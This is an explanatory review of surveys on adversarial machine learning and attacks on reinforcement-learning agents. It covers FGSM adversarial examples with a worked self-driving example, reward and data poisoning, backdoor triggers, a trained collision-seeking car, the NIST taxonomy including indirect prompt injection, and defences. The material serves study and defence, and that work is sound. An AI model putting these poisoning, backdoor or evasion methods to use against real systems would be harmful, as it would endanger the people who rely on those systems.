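# Surveys of attacks and defences in reinforcement learning and adversarial machine learning, and how to use them

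## Reinforcement learning, attacks and threat models

Adversarial machine learning is the study of how people can manipulate systems that learn from data, and how to build systems that withstand this. Much of the early work concerned classifiers, which are programs that label an input, such as an email as spam or a photograph as showing a stop sign. Reinforcement learning trains an agent, a program that takes actions in an environment, receives numerical rewards and adjusts its behaviour to collect more of them. Researchers have used it to play Go and video games, steer robots and cars, and manage power grids. Attackers can target an agent in all the ways they can target a classifier, and can also interfere with its rewards, actions and environment. Since 2018, several surveys have tried to organise these attacks and the defences against them, but they assume the reader knows a fair amount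 of vocabulary.

### An agent and its environment

In a simple example, a program drives a car on a two-lane motorway and must choose at every time step whether to keep its lane or move left. The state, s, is the whole situation at that moment, including the position and speed of every vehicle and how wet the road is. The program receives only an observation, x, which is the output of the cameras and radar. It uses the observation to select an action, a, and the traffic moves on to a new state, s′. The transition function T(s′ | s, a) gives the probability of each possible new state, so it covers both the physics of the car and the habits of other drivers. Each step also produces a reward, a number the designers have assigned to what just happened, such as 1 for a step spent behind a slow lorry, 2 for a step at full speed, and −10 for a collision.

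The policy, π, is the rule by which the agent chooses an action from what it observes. Some policies always give the same action for the same observation; others keep an element of chance, and π(a | x) is then the probability of action a given observation x. Training aims at the policy with the highest expected discounted return. The return of one run is

R = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where r₀, r₁ and so on are the successive rewards and the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Put γ at 0.9. If the car stays behind the lorry for three steps, its return is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71. If it pulls out, gains two fast steps and then collides with a car coming up from behind, its return is 2 + 1.8 − 8.1 = −4.3. For the first two steps, pulling out looks like the better choice.

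The Q-value Q(s, a) is the return to expect from taking action a in state s and following the policy from then on. It obeys a recursive equation:

Q(s, a) = Σ T(s′ | s, a) · [ R(s, a, s′) + γ Σ π(a′ | s′) Q(s′, a′) ]

The outer sum is over the possible next states, and the inner sum is over the possible next actions. The value of an action is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the state it leads to. An agent with good Q-value estimates only has to pick the action with the highest estimate.

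In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network supplies the estimates. *The Faults in Our π*s* (Behzadan and Munir, 2018) describes the best-known early design, the deep Q-network (DQN), which learned Atari games from screen pixels. The agent stores each transition (state, action, reward, next state) in a memory as it plays. The training program draws random batches from that memory and moves the network's estimate for each stored action slightly towards the reward received plus γ times the highest Q-value available in the next state. Early in training, the agent often acts at random to find out what happens. This is called exploration, and the designers reduce it as training goes on. Other algorithms adjust the policy directly instead of using Q-values, or combine the two approaches.

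A Markov decision process (MDP) models reinforcement learning with states S, actions A, transition probabilities T and rewards R, and the agent knows which state it is in. In a partially observable MDP (POMDP), the agent receives observations instead and does not know the true state. Schott, Delas and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training*, write the POMDP as (S, A, T, R, X, O), where X is the set of possible observations and O(x | s) is the probability of observing x when the true state is s. Since one observation may omit relevant information, agents in a POMDP often use a history of observations. The DQN, for example, received four consecutive frames at a time because a single frame does not show which way anything is moving.

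The two extra symbols matter for security because they let us represent interference with the car's observations separately from changes to the traffic, which a plain MDP does not. Shining a laser into the car's camera alters O but leaves the traffic as it was, whereas braking hard in front of the car changes the traffic itself.

### What the attacker wants, knows and can change

A threat model is a description of the attacker's goal, knowledge, capability and budget. Calling an agent robust means little without one, because an agent that tolerates camera noise may have no protection against false rewards.

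The attacker's goal may be general (lower the agent's return) or specific (make this car crash at this junction). Capability is what the attacker can affect, such as sensor readings, rewards, stored experience or other vehicles, and the budget is how much the attacker can affect it. For attacks on images, Behzadan and Munir define the budget by the maximum number of pixels altered per step and the maximum frequency of alterations, such as one frame in every N.

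Attacks are usually divided into white-box and black-box, according to what the attacker knows. A white-box attacker knows the target completely, including its architecture, parameters and training data. Few real attackers know this much, but Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) explain in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), that studying the case tests a system and its defences against the worst adversary. White-box attacks include adaptive attacks, in which the attacker knows which defence is in place and designs the attack around it. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about the target and works through the same interface as ordinary users, sending queries and reading the answers. Grey-box attacks fall in between, for instance when the attacker knows the architecture but not the parameters.

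When the target is an agent, the attacker's knowledge of the environment also matters. Behzadan and Munir use the video game Pong as an example. An attacker who knows the game's dynamics and can watch every move the agent makes can predict future states and plan a sequence of perturbations. If the attacker's observations of those moves are noisy or intermittent, such planning may be infeasible, however well the attacker knows the game.

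Attacks also differ in when they happen. Training time is the period before the policy is fixed, and deployment time is the period after. Papers also call deployment time test, inference or execution time. In an evasion attack, which happens at deployment time, the attacker changes a trained model's inputs but not the model. Poisoning corrupts what a model learns from, which is mostly the training data for a classifier but includes the rewards and the training environment for an agent. Behzadan and Munir give the example of a car whose reward depends on its GPS-measured distance from the destination. An attacker who can fake the GPS signal can fake the rewards, and the car learns to navigate wrongly. Schott and colleagues point out that an agent uses the reward only in training, so faking rewards has no effect once learning has stopped. It still works on an agent that goes on learning while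 in service.

A backdoor is behaviour that an attacker plants in a model and that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. The example in the NIST glossary is a square of white pixels that makes an image classifier output whatever label the attacker selected. For the car, the trigger might be a particular sticker on the back of the lorry, and the car would drive well and pass its tests until the sticker came into view. Backdoor poisoning normally requires more access than evasion does because, as Vassilev and colleagues note, the attacker must control both the training data and the later inputs.

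### Adversarial examples and the one-step attack

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has altered slightly, within a set limit, so that a trained model gives a wrong output. Schott and colleagues write the search for one as an optimisation problem:

maximise L( f(x), f(x′) ) over x′, subject to ‖x − x′‖ₚ ≤ ε

Here f is the model, x the original input and x′ the altered one. L measures how far the two outputs differ, and ε is the budget. The norm ‖·‖ₚ measures the size of the alteration, so the choice of norm determines what "slightly" means. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any single entry, so an attacker under an L∞ limit may change every pixel a little. The L₀ norm counts the altered entries, so an attacker under that limit may change a few pixels completely. Some attacks instead search for the smallest alteration that changes the output at all.

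A white-box attacker can get an approximate answer very cheaply. The gradient of the model's error J with respect to the input shows, for each entry, whether raising it would raise or lower the error. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, proposed taking a single step:

x′ = x + ε · sign( ∇ₓ J(θ, x, y) )

Here θ is the model's parameters and y is the correct label. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) uses the sign function to keep only the direction of each slope, so every entry of the input moves by exactly ε in the direction that increases the model's error. To attack an agent, the attacker uses the policy's output instead of a classifier's and measures the error against the action the agent would otherwise have taken.

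As a worked example, suppose the car's Q-values are linear in four readings, each scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The Q-gap, defined as Q(keep lane) − Q(move left), is then a weighted sum of the readings. The car keeps its lane while the gap is positive.

| Reading | Weight | True value | Altered value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed of the car behind, left lane | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.54 |
| Distance to that car | −0.5 | 0.4 | 0.46 |
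| Free road ahead, own lane | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.44 |
| Free road ahead, left lane | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.56 |
| Q-gap | | 0.1 | −0.02 |

With the true values the gap is 0.3 − 0.2 + 0.25 − 0.25 = 0.1, and the car stays where it is. The attacker moves each reading by 0.06 against the sign of its weight. Each move reduces the gap by 0.03, so the four together reduce it by 0.12, and the car pulls out in front of the vehicle behind it. Any move above 0.05 per reading would have been enough. Random errors of the same size would seldom change the action, because only one of the sixteen ways to move four readings up or down by 0.06 does so.

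More readings make the attack easier. Goodfellow and colleagues showed that if the input has n entries and the average size of a weight is m, the step changes the output by εmn, while no entry changes by more than ε. With 400 readings and weights of the same size, a shift of little more than 0.0005 in each would close the same gap. An image has many thousands of entries, so an even smaller shift in each could be enough.

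For a linear model, no other alteration within the L∞ limit does more damage than FGSM. In the same paper, a logistic regression that classified handwritten 3s and 7s went from 1.6% error to 99% at ε = 0.25. A neural network misclassified 89.4% of the digits altered by FGSM, with an average confidence of 97.6%. Training similar networks on digits with random noise barely helped, leaving errors of 86.2% and 90.4% for two kinds of noise. Training on FGSM examples, which is known as adversarial training, brought the error down to 17.9%.

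Goodfellow and colleagues concluded that neural networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like linear models, but *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this assumption directly and found that networks are less linear along the FGSM direction than along random ones. The table above therefore shows how small changes can add up, but it does not describe well what happens inside a deep network.

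Black-box attackers cannot compute the target model's gradient directly, but they can estimate it from queries. Vassilev and colleagues report that recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. Attackers can also rely on transferability, the tendency of an adversarial example made for one model to work on another. They train a substitute model, run a white-box attack on it and present the result to the real target. The success rate varies. When Goodfellow and colleagues swapped examples between an ordinary network and an adversarially trained one, those made on the ordinary network fooled the adversarially trained one 19.6% of the time, and those made on the adversarially trained network fooled the ordinary one 40.9% of the time. Examples seem to transfer partly because models trained for the same task have overlapping decision boundaries. The first attacks on trained game-playing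 agents, in 2017, exploited transferability.

### Why a sequence of decisions is different

An agent has to continue from the state its mistake led to, whereas a classifier's mistake on one photograph doesn't affect the next. Schott and colleagues distinguish false observations from changes to the environment's dynamics. A false observation affects the rest of a run only if it changes the action at that step. If the attacker had moved the four readings by 0.04, the gap would have shrunk to 0.02 and the car would have driven on exactly as before. A change to the dynamics alters the next state directly, and with it everything that follows.

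Long runs also give the attacker many chances. If an attack has a 1% chance of flipping each decision, independently of the others, it has about a 95% chance of flipping at least one in 300 decisions, which take half a minute at ten a second.

An attack can change an agent's action without doing any harm, for example by making a car move left on an empty road. Some attacks maximise the immediate difference between the action the agent takes and the one it would have taken. Others minimise the return over the whole run, or maximise a reward the attacker has made up, such as one for crashing. These attacks may leave the car alone for most of the journey and interfere only at the moment that matters. The loss of return is therefore a better measure of attacks on agents than the share of inputs the model gets wrong, which is the usual measure for attacks on classifiers.

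Delayed rewards make attacks harder for a defender to detect. In chess, an example Behzadan and Munir use, there may be no reward until the game is over. A defender can check a classifier against labelled data at once, but can't tell from a lost game which move an attacker induced, if any. Many agents also keep some randomness after training, so an odd move may be the result of an attack or of the policy's own random choice.

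Supervised learning, which uses labelled examples, generally draws on a data set sampled from a fixed distribution, and defenders against poisoning have mostly looked for shifts in that distribution. A reinforcement learning agent gathers its own data, and its exploration constantly shifts the distribution even without an attacker. Behzadan and Munir conclude that poisoning an agent, and protecting one, are fundamentally different problems from their supervised counterparts. Poisoning an agent can also reduce the data that would correct the damage, which does not happen with a fixed data set. In the lane-change example, if an attacker falsifies the rewards for the car's first few moves to the left, the Q-value of moving left drops. The car then moves left less often and collects fewer of the true rewards that would have corrected the estimate.

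### Surveys, systematisations and taxonomies

Several kinds of document organise this field, and they serve different purposes. A survey tries to cover the literature on a topic, grouping papers and pointing out gaps. *Challenges and Countermeasures for Adversarial Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ilahi, Usama and colleagues, 2020) is typical. It is presented as a comprehensive review and a roadmap for researchers and practitioners, and it sorts attacks by the component of the learning process that the attacker targets. This grouping is the authors' choice, and another survey may classify the same attack differently.

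A systematisation of knowledge, or SoK, is a type of paper from computer-security conferences. It may omit many papers, but it should provide a framework for comparing scattered results and some judgement about which of the field's assumptions hold up. Surveys can overlap with SoKs. Schott and colleagues call their work a survey, but one of its stated aims, as in an SoK, is to bring the various formulations of adversarial learning for agents into a single framework.

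The NIST report by Vassilev and colleagues is meant to get people to use the same terms. It supplies definitions and a classification for other standards and practice guides to build on. Vassilev and colleagues say it is "not intended to provide an exhaustive survey" of a literature in which they counted more than 11,354 items on one preprint server from 2021 to July 2024. The report's guidance is voluntary and has no legal force.

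Such a vocabulary needs revising as the systems change. NIST released a draft edition of *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin, 2026) on 9 November 2026. Its aim is still a common language, but it uses "SI", for super intelligence, where the 2025 edition uses "AI". The draft focuses on attacks on agentic systems, according to NIST (2026), and has a separate index for them. NIST is taking comments until 18 December 2026.

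## General surveys of adversarial machine learning and the NIST taxonomy

Some of the earliest classifications of attacks on learning systems come from research on spam filters and intrusion detectors, which watch network traffic for signs of a break-in. Experts used to write the rules for both by hand. When researchers began to train them on data instead, spammers and intruders gained a new way to attack, because they supplied some of that data.

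### Eight classes of attack

In *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?*, Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2006) took an intrusion detector as their running example. They used "intrusion" for an attempt against a computer and "attack" for an attempt against the learning system that protects it. They described attacks along three axes.

The influence axis separates attacks by whether they affect training. A causative attack changes what the system learns through control over its training data. An exploratory attack exploits mistakes the system already makes, without affecting training, often after probing it with test inputs. On the security violation axis, an integrity attack gets something harmful past the system, and an availability attack causes so many errors that the system becomes useless. The specificity axis runs from targeted attacks, which concern one input or a few, to indiscriminate attacks,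 in which the attacker doesn't care which inputs succeed. Most researchers now say "poisoning" for causative attacks and "evasion" for exploratory attacks on integrity.

Three axes with two options each give eight classes of attack. *The security of machine learning* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2010) illustrates them with the example of a spammer and a filter that retrains on new mail.

| Class | What the spammer does | Targeted version | Indiscriminate version |
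|---|---|---|---|
| Causative integrity | Sends harmless mail with the words of a planned spam, so that the filter learns to accept them | One particular spam | Any of several variants |
| Causative availability | Sends spam full of ordinary words, so that the filter learns to block normal mail | One particular message | A large share of normal mail |
| Exploratory integrity | Disguises or rewords spam until the filter accepts it | One chosen spam | Whichever spam gets through |
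| Exploratory availability | Gives the victim's address as the sender of spam, so that bounces and angry replies bury the inbox | One person's inbox | Any of several inboxes |

In their example of a causative integrity attack, a spammer wants to advertise with the words "What watch do you want? Really, buy it now!" The spammer first sends out a warning made of the same words, "Watch what you buy now! Do you really want it?" A filter that looks only at which words occur can't tell the two apart, so once it has learned to accept the warning, it also accepts the advertisement.

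Barreno and colleagues also wrote attacks as a game. The defender chooses a learning procedure H, and the attacker chooses a procedure A for producing the data that the classifier will meet in use. The result then follows in four steps:

X ~ P,  f = H(X),  E ~ A(X, f),  cost = Σ C(x, f(x), y)

The training set X comes from a distribution P, and H turns it into a classifier f. The attacker, who may know something about both, supplies the data E. The sum is over the inputs x in E and their true labels y, and C is the cost of each answer to the defender. The attacker cannot influence P in an exploratory attack, but can in a causative attack, and so also influences f. The other two axes affect only C. An integrity attack assigns high costs to harmful inputs that get through, while an availability attack assigns them to harmless inputs that the system blocks. A targeted attack concentrates the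 high costs on a few inputs. Learning methods usually assume that X and E come from the same distribution, and the attacker can break that assumption in either an exploratory or a causative attack.

An attacker may need to control only a small part of the training data. Barreno and colleagues discuss a theorem by Kearns and Li about learners that must, with high probability, reduce their error rate to ε. In general, an attacker can prevent this by controlling a fraction ε/(1 + ε) of the training examples. For an error rate of 5%, that is one example in 21.

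### Testing the classes on a spam filter

Barreno and colleagues tried some of these attacks on SpamBayes, an open-source filter that sorts mail into legitimate, spam and unsure. They trained it on inboxes of about 1,000 messages, half of them spam, and it recognised 97% of legitimate mail. They then made 1% of the training messages, about ten, attack emails filled with dictionary words. This is an indiscriminate causative attack on availability, because the filter learns to associate ordinary words with spam. The share of legitimate mail it recognised fell to 66% with words from a spell-checker's dictionary, 47% with words from Usenet, an early network of discussion groups, and 4.6% with an optimal word list.

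The same paper describes a defence, Reject On Negative Impact (RONI). For each new message, the defender trains small classifiers with and without it, compares their accuracy on messages with known labels, and discards the message if including it lowers accuracy by an unusual amount. RONI caught every dictionary email, and the filter went back to recognising 95% of legitimate mail.

RONI did much worse against a targeted attack, in which the attacker guesses the words of one future message and sends spam containing them. When the attacker guessed every word, the undefended filter never classified the target message as legitimate, while the filter with RONI did so 21% of the time. RONI removed only a quarter of the attack emails, probably because the messages it used for testing had little in common with the target. A defence that stops indiscriminate poisoning completely may therefore do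 little against a targeted attack, so specificity matters to the defender as well as to the attacker. RONI also made training about a hundred times slower.

Barreno and colleagues analysed only systems that classify inputs as harmful or harmless. Their definitions of integrity and availability don't directly fit a self-driving car's policy, which chooses between actions, because a wrong lane change is neither a false alarm nor a missed intrusion.

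### The field before 2014

Biggio and Roli argued in their 2018 survey, *Wild Patterns: Ten Years After the Rise of Adversarial Machine Learning*, that the field began before 2014, the starting date in many accounts. Those accounts begin with the discovery by Szegedy and colleagues that tiny changes to an image can fool a deep neural network. Tekeste, Al-Hussaeni and colleagues (2026) also reject the 2014 date, calling it "a widespread misconception" in *Adversarial Machine Learning: A 20-Year Survey of Attacks, Defenses, and Standards*, but they cite *Wild Patterns* as one of several surveys that accept it.

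The earlier work covers evasion and poisoning attacks. In evasion, Matsumoto and colleagues got fake fingerprints past fingerprint readers. In 2004 Dalvi and colleagues showed that small changes to the text of a spam email could get it past a linear filter, and Lowd and Meek soon did the same by adding "good words", which are common in normal mail and rare in spam. In poisoning, Vassilev and colleagues date the first known attack to 2006, when Perdisci and colleagues fed false traffic to Polygraph, a program that learned to recognise computer worms. A workshop on learning in adversarial environments followed in 2007. The name "adversarial machine learning" is also older than 2014. Huang, Joseph and colleagues used it in a paper, which grew out of a 2010 talk, that classified attacks on systems that learn continuously.

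Claims about what came first in this literature need checking. *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* (Biggio, Nelson and Laskov, 2012) says that earlier research had studied poisoning only for simple anomaly detectors, but Nelson was the lead author of a 2008 paper on poisoning SpamBayes, which is a classifier. Vassilev and colleagues name work by Kearns and Li from 1988 as the earliest known case of evasion. This looks like a mistake, because Kearns and Li studied errors planted in training data, and Barreno and colleagues list their work under causative attacks.

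In 2013 Szegedy and colleagues and Biggio and colleagues independently found that an attacker can use a model's own gradient to construct adversarial examples. This made attacks on deep networks easy to produce and measure, and research on images grew quickly. Deliberate evasion outside the laboratory still looks more like what the early spammers did. Vassilev and colleagues describe a study that found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 samples that a commercial phishing-page detector had marked as uncertain. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images without optimising anything. In the second half of 2020, the identity-checking service ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its checks with masks, deepfakes and pictures of other people. Threat models that limit the attacker to small perturbations (a small ε) describe these attacks poorly.

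### How NIST classifies an attack

The 2025 edition of the NIST taxonomy, by Vassilev and colleagues, classifies attacks by the type of AI system, the stage of the system's life cycle at which the attack happens, and the attacker's goal, capabilities and knowledge. It divides knowledge into the usual white-box, grey-box and black-box categories.

The type of system is either predictive or generative, and each type has its own taxonomy. Predictive AI gives a label or a number, such as "spam" or an estimated price. Generative AI produces new content, such as text or images. The two types overlap because people also use generative models for predictive tasks, such as judging whether a review is favourable.

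Attackers can have three goals against both types of system. An availability breakdown denies other people timely and reliable use of the system. An integrity violation makes the system work against its intended purpose and produce what the attacker wants. A privacy compromise leaks restricted information about the training data or the model. Attackers of generative systems can have a fourth goal, misuse enablement, which means getting round the restrictions that the owner has placed on the system's use. The attacker is often the user, as when someone words a request so that a chatbot gives dangerous instructions it would normally refuse to give.

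These definitions are broader than those of Barreno and colleagues because they don't depend on two kinds of error. They also include much of what the specificity axis covered. Poisoning that degrades a model's answers generally counts as an attack on availability, because nobody can use the model any more, whereas poisoning that changes a few chosen answers counts as an attack on integrity.

Some categories in the older scheme now contain more attacks. In 2010, Barreno and colleagues knew of few exploratory availability attacks on learning components, and imagined one in which a spammer floods a filter with images that take a long time to process. Researchers have since built such attacks for neural networks. NIST calls them energy-latency attacks, and an attacker needs only the ability to send inputs. Barreno and colleagues left privacy for future research, and NIST now lists four classes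 of privacy attack on predictive AI: reconstructing training data, finding out whether a given record was in it, inferring its general properties, and extracting the model.

For predictive AI, Vassilev and colleagues list six capabilities.

| Capability | What it means | Attacks that use it |
|---|---|---|
| Training data control | The attacker inserts or changes training samples | Data poisoning, backdoors |
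| Model control | The attacker changes the model's parameters | Model poisoning |
| Testing data control | The attacker changes inputs at deployment time | Evasion, backdoors |
| Label limit | The attacker cannot choose the labels of the poisoned samples | Clean-label poisoning |
| Source code control | The attacker changes the training code or a library it uses | Backdoors, supply-chain attacks |
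| Query access | The attacker sends inputs and reads the outputs | Black-box evasion, energy-latency and most privacy attacks |

Label limit is really a restriction, but a common one. For example, someone who submits a malicious file to a shared malware database controls the file, but antivirus programs assign its label. Model control often arises in federated learning, where many devices train one model by sending updates to a server. A compromised device can send a false update.

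The generative taxonomy lists four attacker capabilities. Training data control, model control and query access carry over, and resource control is new. An attacker with resource control can change documents or web pages that the model will read during a task. Language models receive instructions and data through the same channel, so a sentence hidden in a web page can act as an instruction. This is called indirect prompt injection, and the victim is often the person using the model. In a direct prompting attack, the user is the attacker and types the hostile input.

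Each class has an identifier, so two organisations can check that they mean the same attack. The first two digits after "NISTAML" usually give the attacker's goal (.01 for availability, .02 for integrity, .03 for privacy, .04 for misuse). The exception is .05, which marks attacks through the supply chain. A third digit gives the class, so evasion is NISTAML.022 and backdoor poisoning is NISTAML.023.

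The numbers don't form a strict hierarchy. Prompt injection is .018, which starts with the same digits as the availability attacks, but the index lists it under all four goals. Model poisoning has three numbers, .011, .026 and .051, for availability, integrity and the supply chain. The body of the report uses .016 and .017 for kinds of indirect prompt injection, but the index omits both. In June 2025 NIST noted on its web page for the report that page x, where the index begins, contains an error. Anyone who cites an identifier should therefore also give the attack's name and goal.

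### Poisoning and the two halves of a backdoor

For poisoning, Vassilev and colleagues drew on the framework in a survey by Cinà and colleagues, and refer readers to it for further attacks and defences. They distinguish four categories. Availability poisoning damages the model's answers in general. Targeted poisoning changes its answers to a few inputs chosen in advance. Backdoor poisoning changes its answers to any input that carries a trigger. Model poisoning uses a different method, in which the attacker changes the model directly, and can have any of these three effects.

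According to Vassilev and colleagues, backdoors are the only attacks in the literature that require control of both training and testing data. The first example, which Gu and colleagues published in 2017, shows why. They added a small patch to some of the training images and changed the labels of those images to a class of their choice, so the classifier learned to associate the patch with that class. This required control of the training data. To trigger the backdoor, the attacker must then add the patch to an image that the classifier sees in use, which requires control of the testing data.

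Targeted poisoning does not need the second step, since the attacker picks the victim input beforehand and can leave it unchanged. But the attack works only on that input or similar ones, whereas a trigger works on any input.

The rule describes the usual route, but the same report includes ways to plant a backdoor without controlling the training data. If a company outsources training to a cloud provider, someone at the provider can plant one through the source code or the structure of the network. In federated learning, an attacker can do it by sending a false update. The attacker still needs a trigger at deployment time in all these cases, but that can be easy to supply. Wenger and colleagues used sunglasses and earrings as triggers for face recognition systems, so an attacker would only have to put them on.

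Poisoning is harder to carry out than evasion because few outsiders can reach the training process. The documented cases involve systems that kept learning from data the public supplied. In 2016, users took less than 24 hours to corrupt Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from its conversations on Twitter. At about the same time, spammers sent millions of emails to mislead Gmail's spam filter. Attackers also submitted near-copies of one family of ransomware to VirusTotal, a service that analyses suspicious files, and the service began to misclassify that family. Barreno and colleagues had warned in 2006 that continuous learning could make causative attacks easier and that gradual attacks might be hard to detect.

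### Defences that mostly lack proofs

Cryptographers can often prove that an algorithm is secure under stated assumptions. Vassilev and colleagues write that no comparable proofs exist for widely used learning algorithms. Most defences are empirical. Developers adopt them "because they appear to work in practice", so a new attack can defeat them.

Researchers have repeatedly broken published defences. Carlini and Wagner got past ten methods for detecting adversarial examples. Tramèr and colleagues broke 13 defences with adaptive attacks, and Tramèr later showed that detecting adversarial examples is as hard as classifying them correctly. Vassilev and colleagues advise anyone who proposes a defence to try seriously to break it. They add that papers on defences use such different assumptions and methods that readers routinely cannot compare their results.

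Three kinds of defence against evasion have held up better. Adversarial training takes a lot of computation and usually lowers accuracy on normal inputs. Randomised smoothing adds random noise to an input many times and returns the model's most common answer. For some inputs, this gives a proof that no alteration below a certain size changes the answer, but the noise lowers accuracy. Formal verification mathematically checks a network's behaviour for every input in a given range, but so far it works poorly on large networks.

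Robustness to poisoning can also be proved. In Deep Partition Aggregation, the defender splits the training data into separate parts, trains a classifier on each part and lets the classifiers vote. A poisoned sample sits in one part, so it can change at most one vote. Suppose that 70 of 100 classifiers vote for one label and 30 for another. Nineteen poisoned samples could at worst make the vote 51 to 49, so the answer would stay the same whatever the samples contained. This guarantee is called certified robustness. It doesn't cover a twentieth poisoned sample, which could force a tie.

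Backdoors are harder to rule out. Khaddaj and colleagues showed that, without assumptions about the attack, nobody can distinguish a backdoor from a feature that occurs naturally in the data. If stop signs in a training set often have a certain sticker, an attacker might have added it as a trigger, or the local stop signs might really have that sticker. Most methods for finding backdoors assume a fixed trigger pattern, and attackers have since designed triggers that move around the image or vary with the input.

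Defences against privacy attacks have the strongest guarantees. Differential privacy sets a mathematical limit on how much any single record can affect an algorithm's output, so by definition it protects against an attacker who wants to know whether a record was in the training data. It offers no guarantee against model extraction. The limit becomes looser as a parameter ε grows (not the ε used for the adversarial example budget), and practitioners often choose large values to keep their results accurate. The US Census Bureau, for example, used 19.61 for its 2020 release.

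### A survey arranged by lifecycle

NIST divides a model's life into training and deployment, while Tekeste and colleagues use four stages: data collection, training, evaluation and deployment. They sort attacks by the stage at which the attacker gets in, and defences by the stage at which developers would apply them. They add governance and regulation to the traditional security goals of confidentiality, integrity and availability, and link the research to industry standards and the EU's AI Act. Their five case studies cover autonomous vehicles, medicine, finance, language processing and connected devices.

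The finer division suits people who build systems, because different teams often run different stages. An attacker who buys an expired web domain and fills it with false data is attacking the collection stage, and the team that downloads the data can check it against a published fingerprint of the original. An attacker who tampers with a training library is attacking the next stage, and checking the data would not reveal the tampering.

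Tekeste and colleagues describe how they chose their sources, so readers can judge what the survey might have missed. They searched IEEE Xplore, the ACM Digital Library, SpringerLink and Google Scholar for work published since 2002, and last updated the search in March 2026. They found 437 candidate sources, removed 25 duplicates and screened the remaining 412. The final bibliography has 253 references, including technical standards and some preprints, so the abstract's "over 250 peer-reviewed contributions" is probably a little high.

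They also acknowledge a bias. Most research on attacks has concerned image classification and language processing, and those two areas largely shaped their taxonomy.

### Reinforcement learning in the general surveys

Tekeste and colleagues searched for general terms such as "adversarial attack", "poisoning attack" and "backdoor attack", combined with words such as "defense", "benchmark" and "survey". They did not search for "reinforcement learning", "agent", "policy" or "reward". Their search could still find papers on agents that used the general vocabulary, but it can't show how much work on agents exists. They mention in passing that false observations and poisoned rewards can affect an agent's decisions.

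Vassilev and colleagues also say little about reinforcement learning in their report. They define it in the glossary and list it as one of several ways to train a model, alongside unsupervised and federated learning. They state that data poisoning applies to all of these, but don't work out what it would mean for an agent. They also note that an attacker can use reinforcement learning to learn which queries will extract a model most efficiently. The remaining mentions concern language models, which developers train with rewards based on human feedback, and the possibility that an attacker might poison the feedback data.

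Readers who look up "agent" in the report may be misled. The glossary defines the term broadly enough to include a program that plays Go, but the section on the security of agents is about software that repeatedly prompts a generative model, usually a language model, and acts on the answers.

None of the six capabilities is defined in terms of rewards, actions or the environment, but some attacks on the self-driving car still fit. False rewards can count as training data control, and a laser shone into the camera as testing data control. Braking hard in front of the car is harder to classify, because the attacker changes the traffic without tampering with any data. The closest capability in the report is resource control, which belongs to the generative taxonomy and was meant for documents and web pages.

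The lifecycle stages also fit a reinforcement learning agent poorly. The agent gathers its own data as it learns, so data collection and training happen at the same time, and an attacker who influences one also influences the other.

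## The parts of an agent open to attack, in Behzadan and Munir (2018)

Behzadan and Munir started their 2018 survey from the agent, whereas NIST starts from data, models and code. They followed the loop in which an agent observes, acts and learns, and considered what an attacker could change at each step. Research on attacking deep reinforcement learning was less than two years old at the time, and their table of attacks lists only nine papers.

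### Five points of attack

An attacker can change the environment itself, so that the true state s becomes s + δ. In Behzadan and Munir's example, someone rearranges obstacles on a road, step by step, to alter a self-driving car's path. They cite their own *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning Framework for Benchmarking Collision Avoidance Mechanisms in Autonomous Vehicles* (2018) for this, but in that paper's experiment they instead trained one car to crash into another in TORCS, a racing simulator. At each step the attacking car lost points equal to its distance from the target, and it gained 200 for a collision. After training, it took an average of 22.44 simulated seconds to hit a car driven by a conventional control program and 51.31 seconds to hit one driven by a learned policy. The attacking car had an adversarial policy, which makes a victim fail through ordinary actions in a shared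 environment. The paper also proposes rewards for pushing the target off its course or into other objects, but the experiment covered only direct collisions.

An attacker can falsify what the car perceives without changing the road itself. Behzadan and Munir write the sensor reading as o = s + α, where α is normally noise but here is chosen by the attacker. Their example is a laser that blinds the car's cameras at successive moments. This could teach the car a wrong policy during training, and could also stop the car from working at all.

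Attacks on the reward signal change what the agent learns to do. If Ṙ is the true reward and Cₛ the corruption in state s, the agent receives R̂(s) = Cₛ(Ṙ) and learns a policy that suits the corrupted reward instead of the true one. The faked GPS signal, which falsely indicates that the car is approaching its destination, is an attack of this kind.

The experience memory holds the transitions a DQN trains on. Someone who breaks into the car's computer during training, or between sessions, can modify the stored transitions or inject new ones. An attacker can also inject transitions without breaking in, by staging events in the environment for the agent to record.

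Actuators are the parts that carry out an action, such as the steering and the brakes. Suppose the policy chooses to keep its lane but an attacker turns the wheel left. The car may crash at once. If the policy is still in training, the memory also stores the consequences of moving left as the result of choosing "keep lane", so the Q-value of keeping the lane falls.

These points overlap because an attacker can enter at one and do damage at another. For example, a faked GPS signal causes a false sensor reading and then a false reward, and tampering with the steering during training corrupts the memory. Anyone using the scheme to classify attacks has to decide whether to record the point of entry or the part that was corrupted.

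### Confidentiality, integrity and availability

Behzadan and Munir apply the three traditional goals of computer security to an agent. Integrity is its ability to learn and carry out policies as the designer intended. Unlike Barreno and colleagues' definition, this one covers a wrong lane change. Availability is the agent's ability to train or act when needed. An attacker can violate it by preventing training from converging or the agent from responding to its surroundings. Confidentiality covers the reward function, the training algorithm and its settings, and the learned policy. Stealing a policy harms its owner commercially and helps the thief plan more precise attacks.

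Behzadan and Munir distinguish integrity from availability differently than NIST does. If an attacker poisons an agent's training so that it loses every game, the agent still acts on time, so in Behzadan and Munir's terms the attacker has violated its integrity, whereas NIST would generally count this as an attack on availability.

### What the attacker does and knows

In a passive attack, the attacker watches what the agent observes and does, and infers its policy or parameters without disturbing it. In an active attack, such as evasion, the attacker tries to change what the agent does. A passive attack can help prepare an active one, since a good copy of the policy can serve as the substitute model in a transfer attack.

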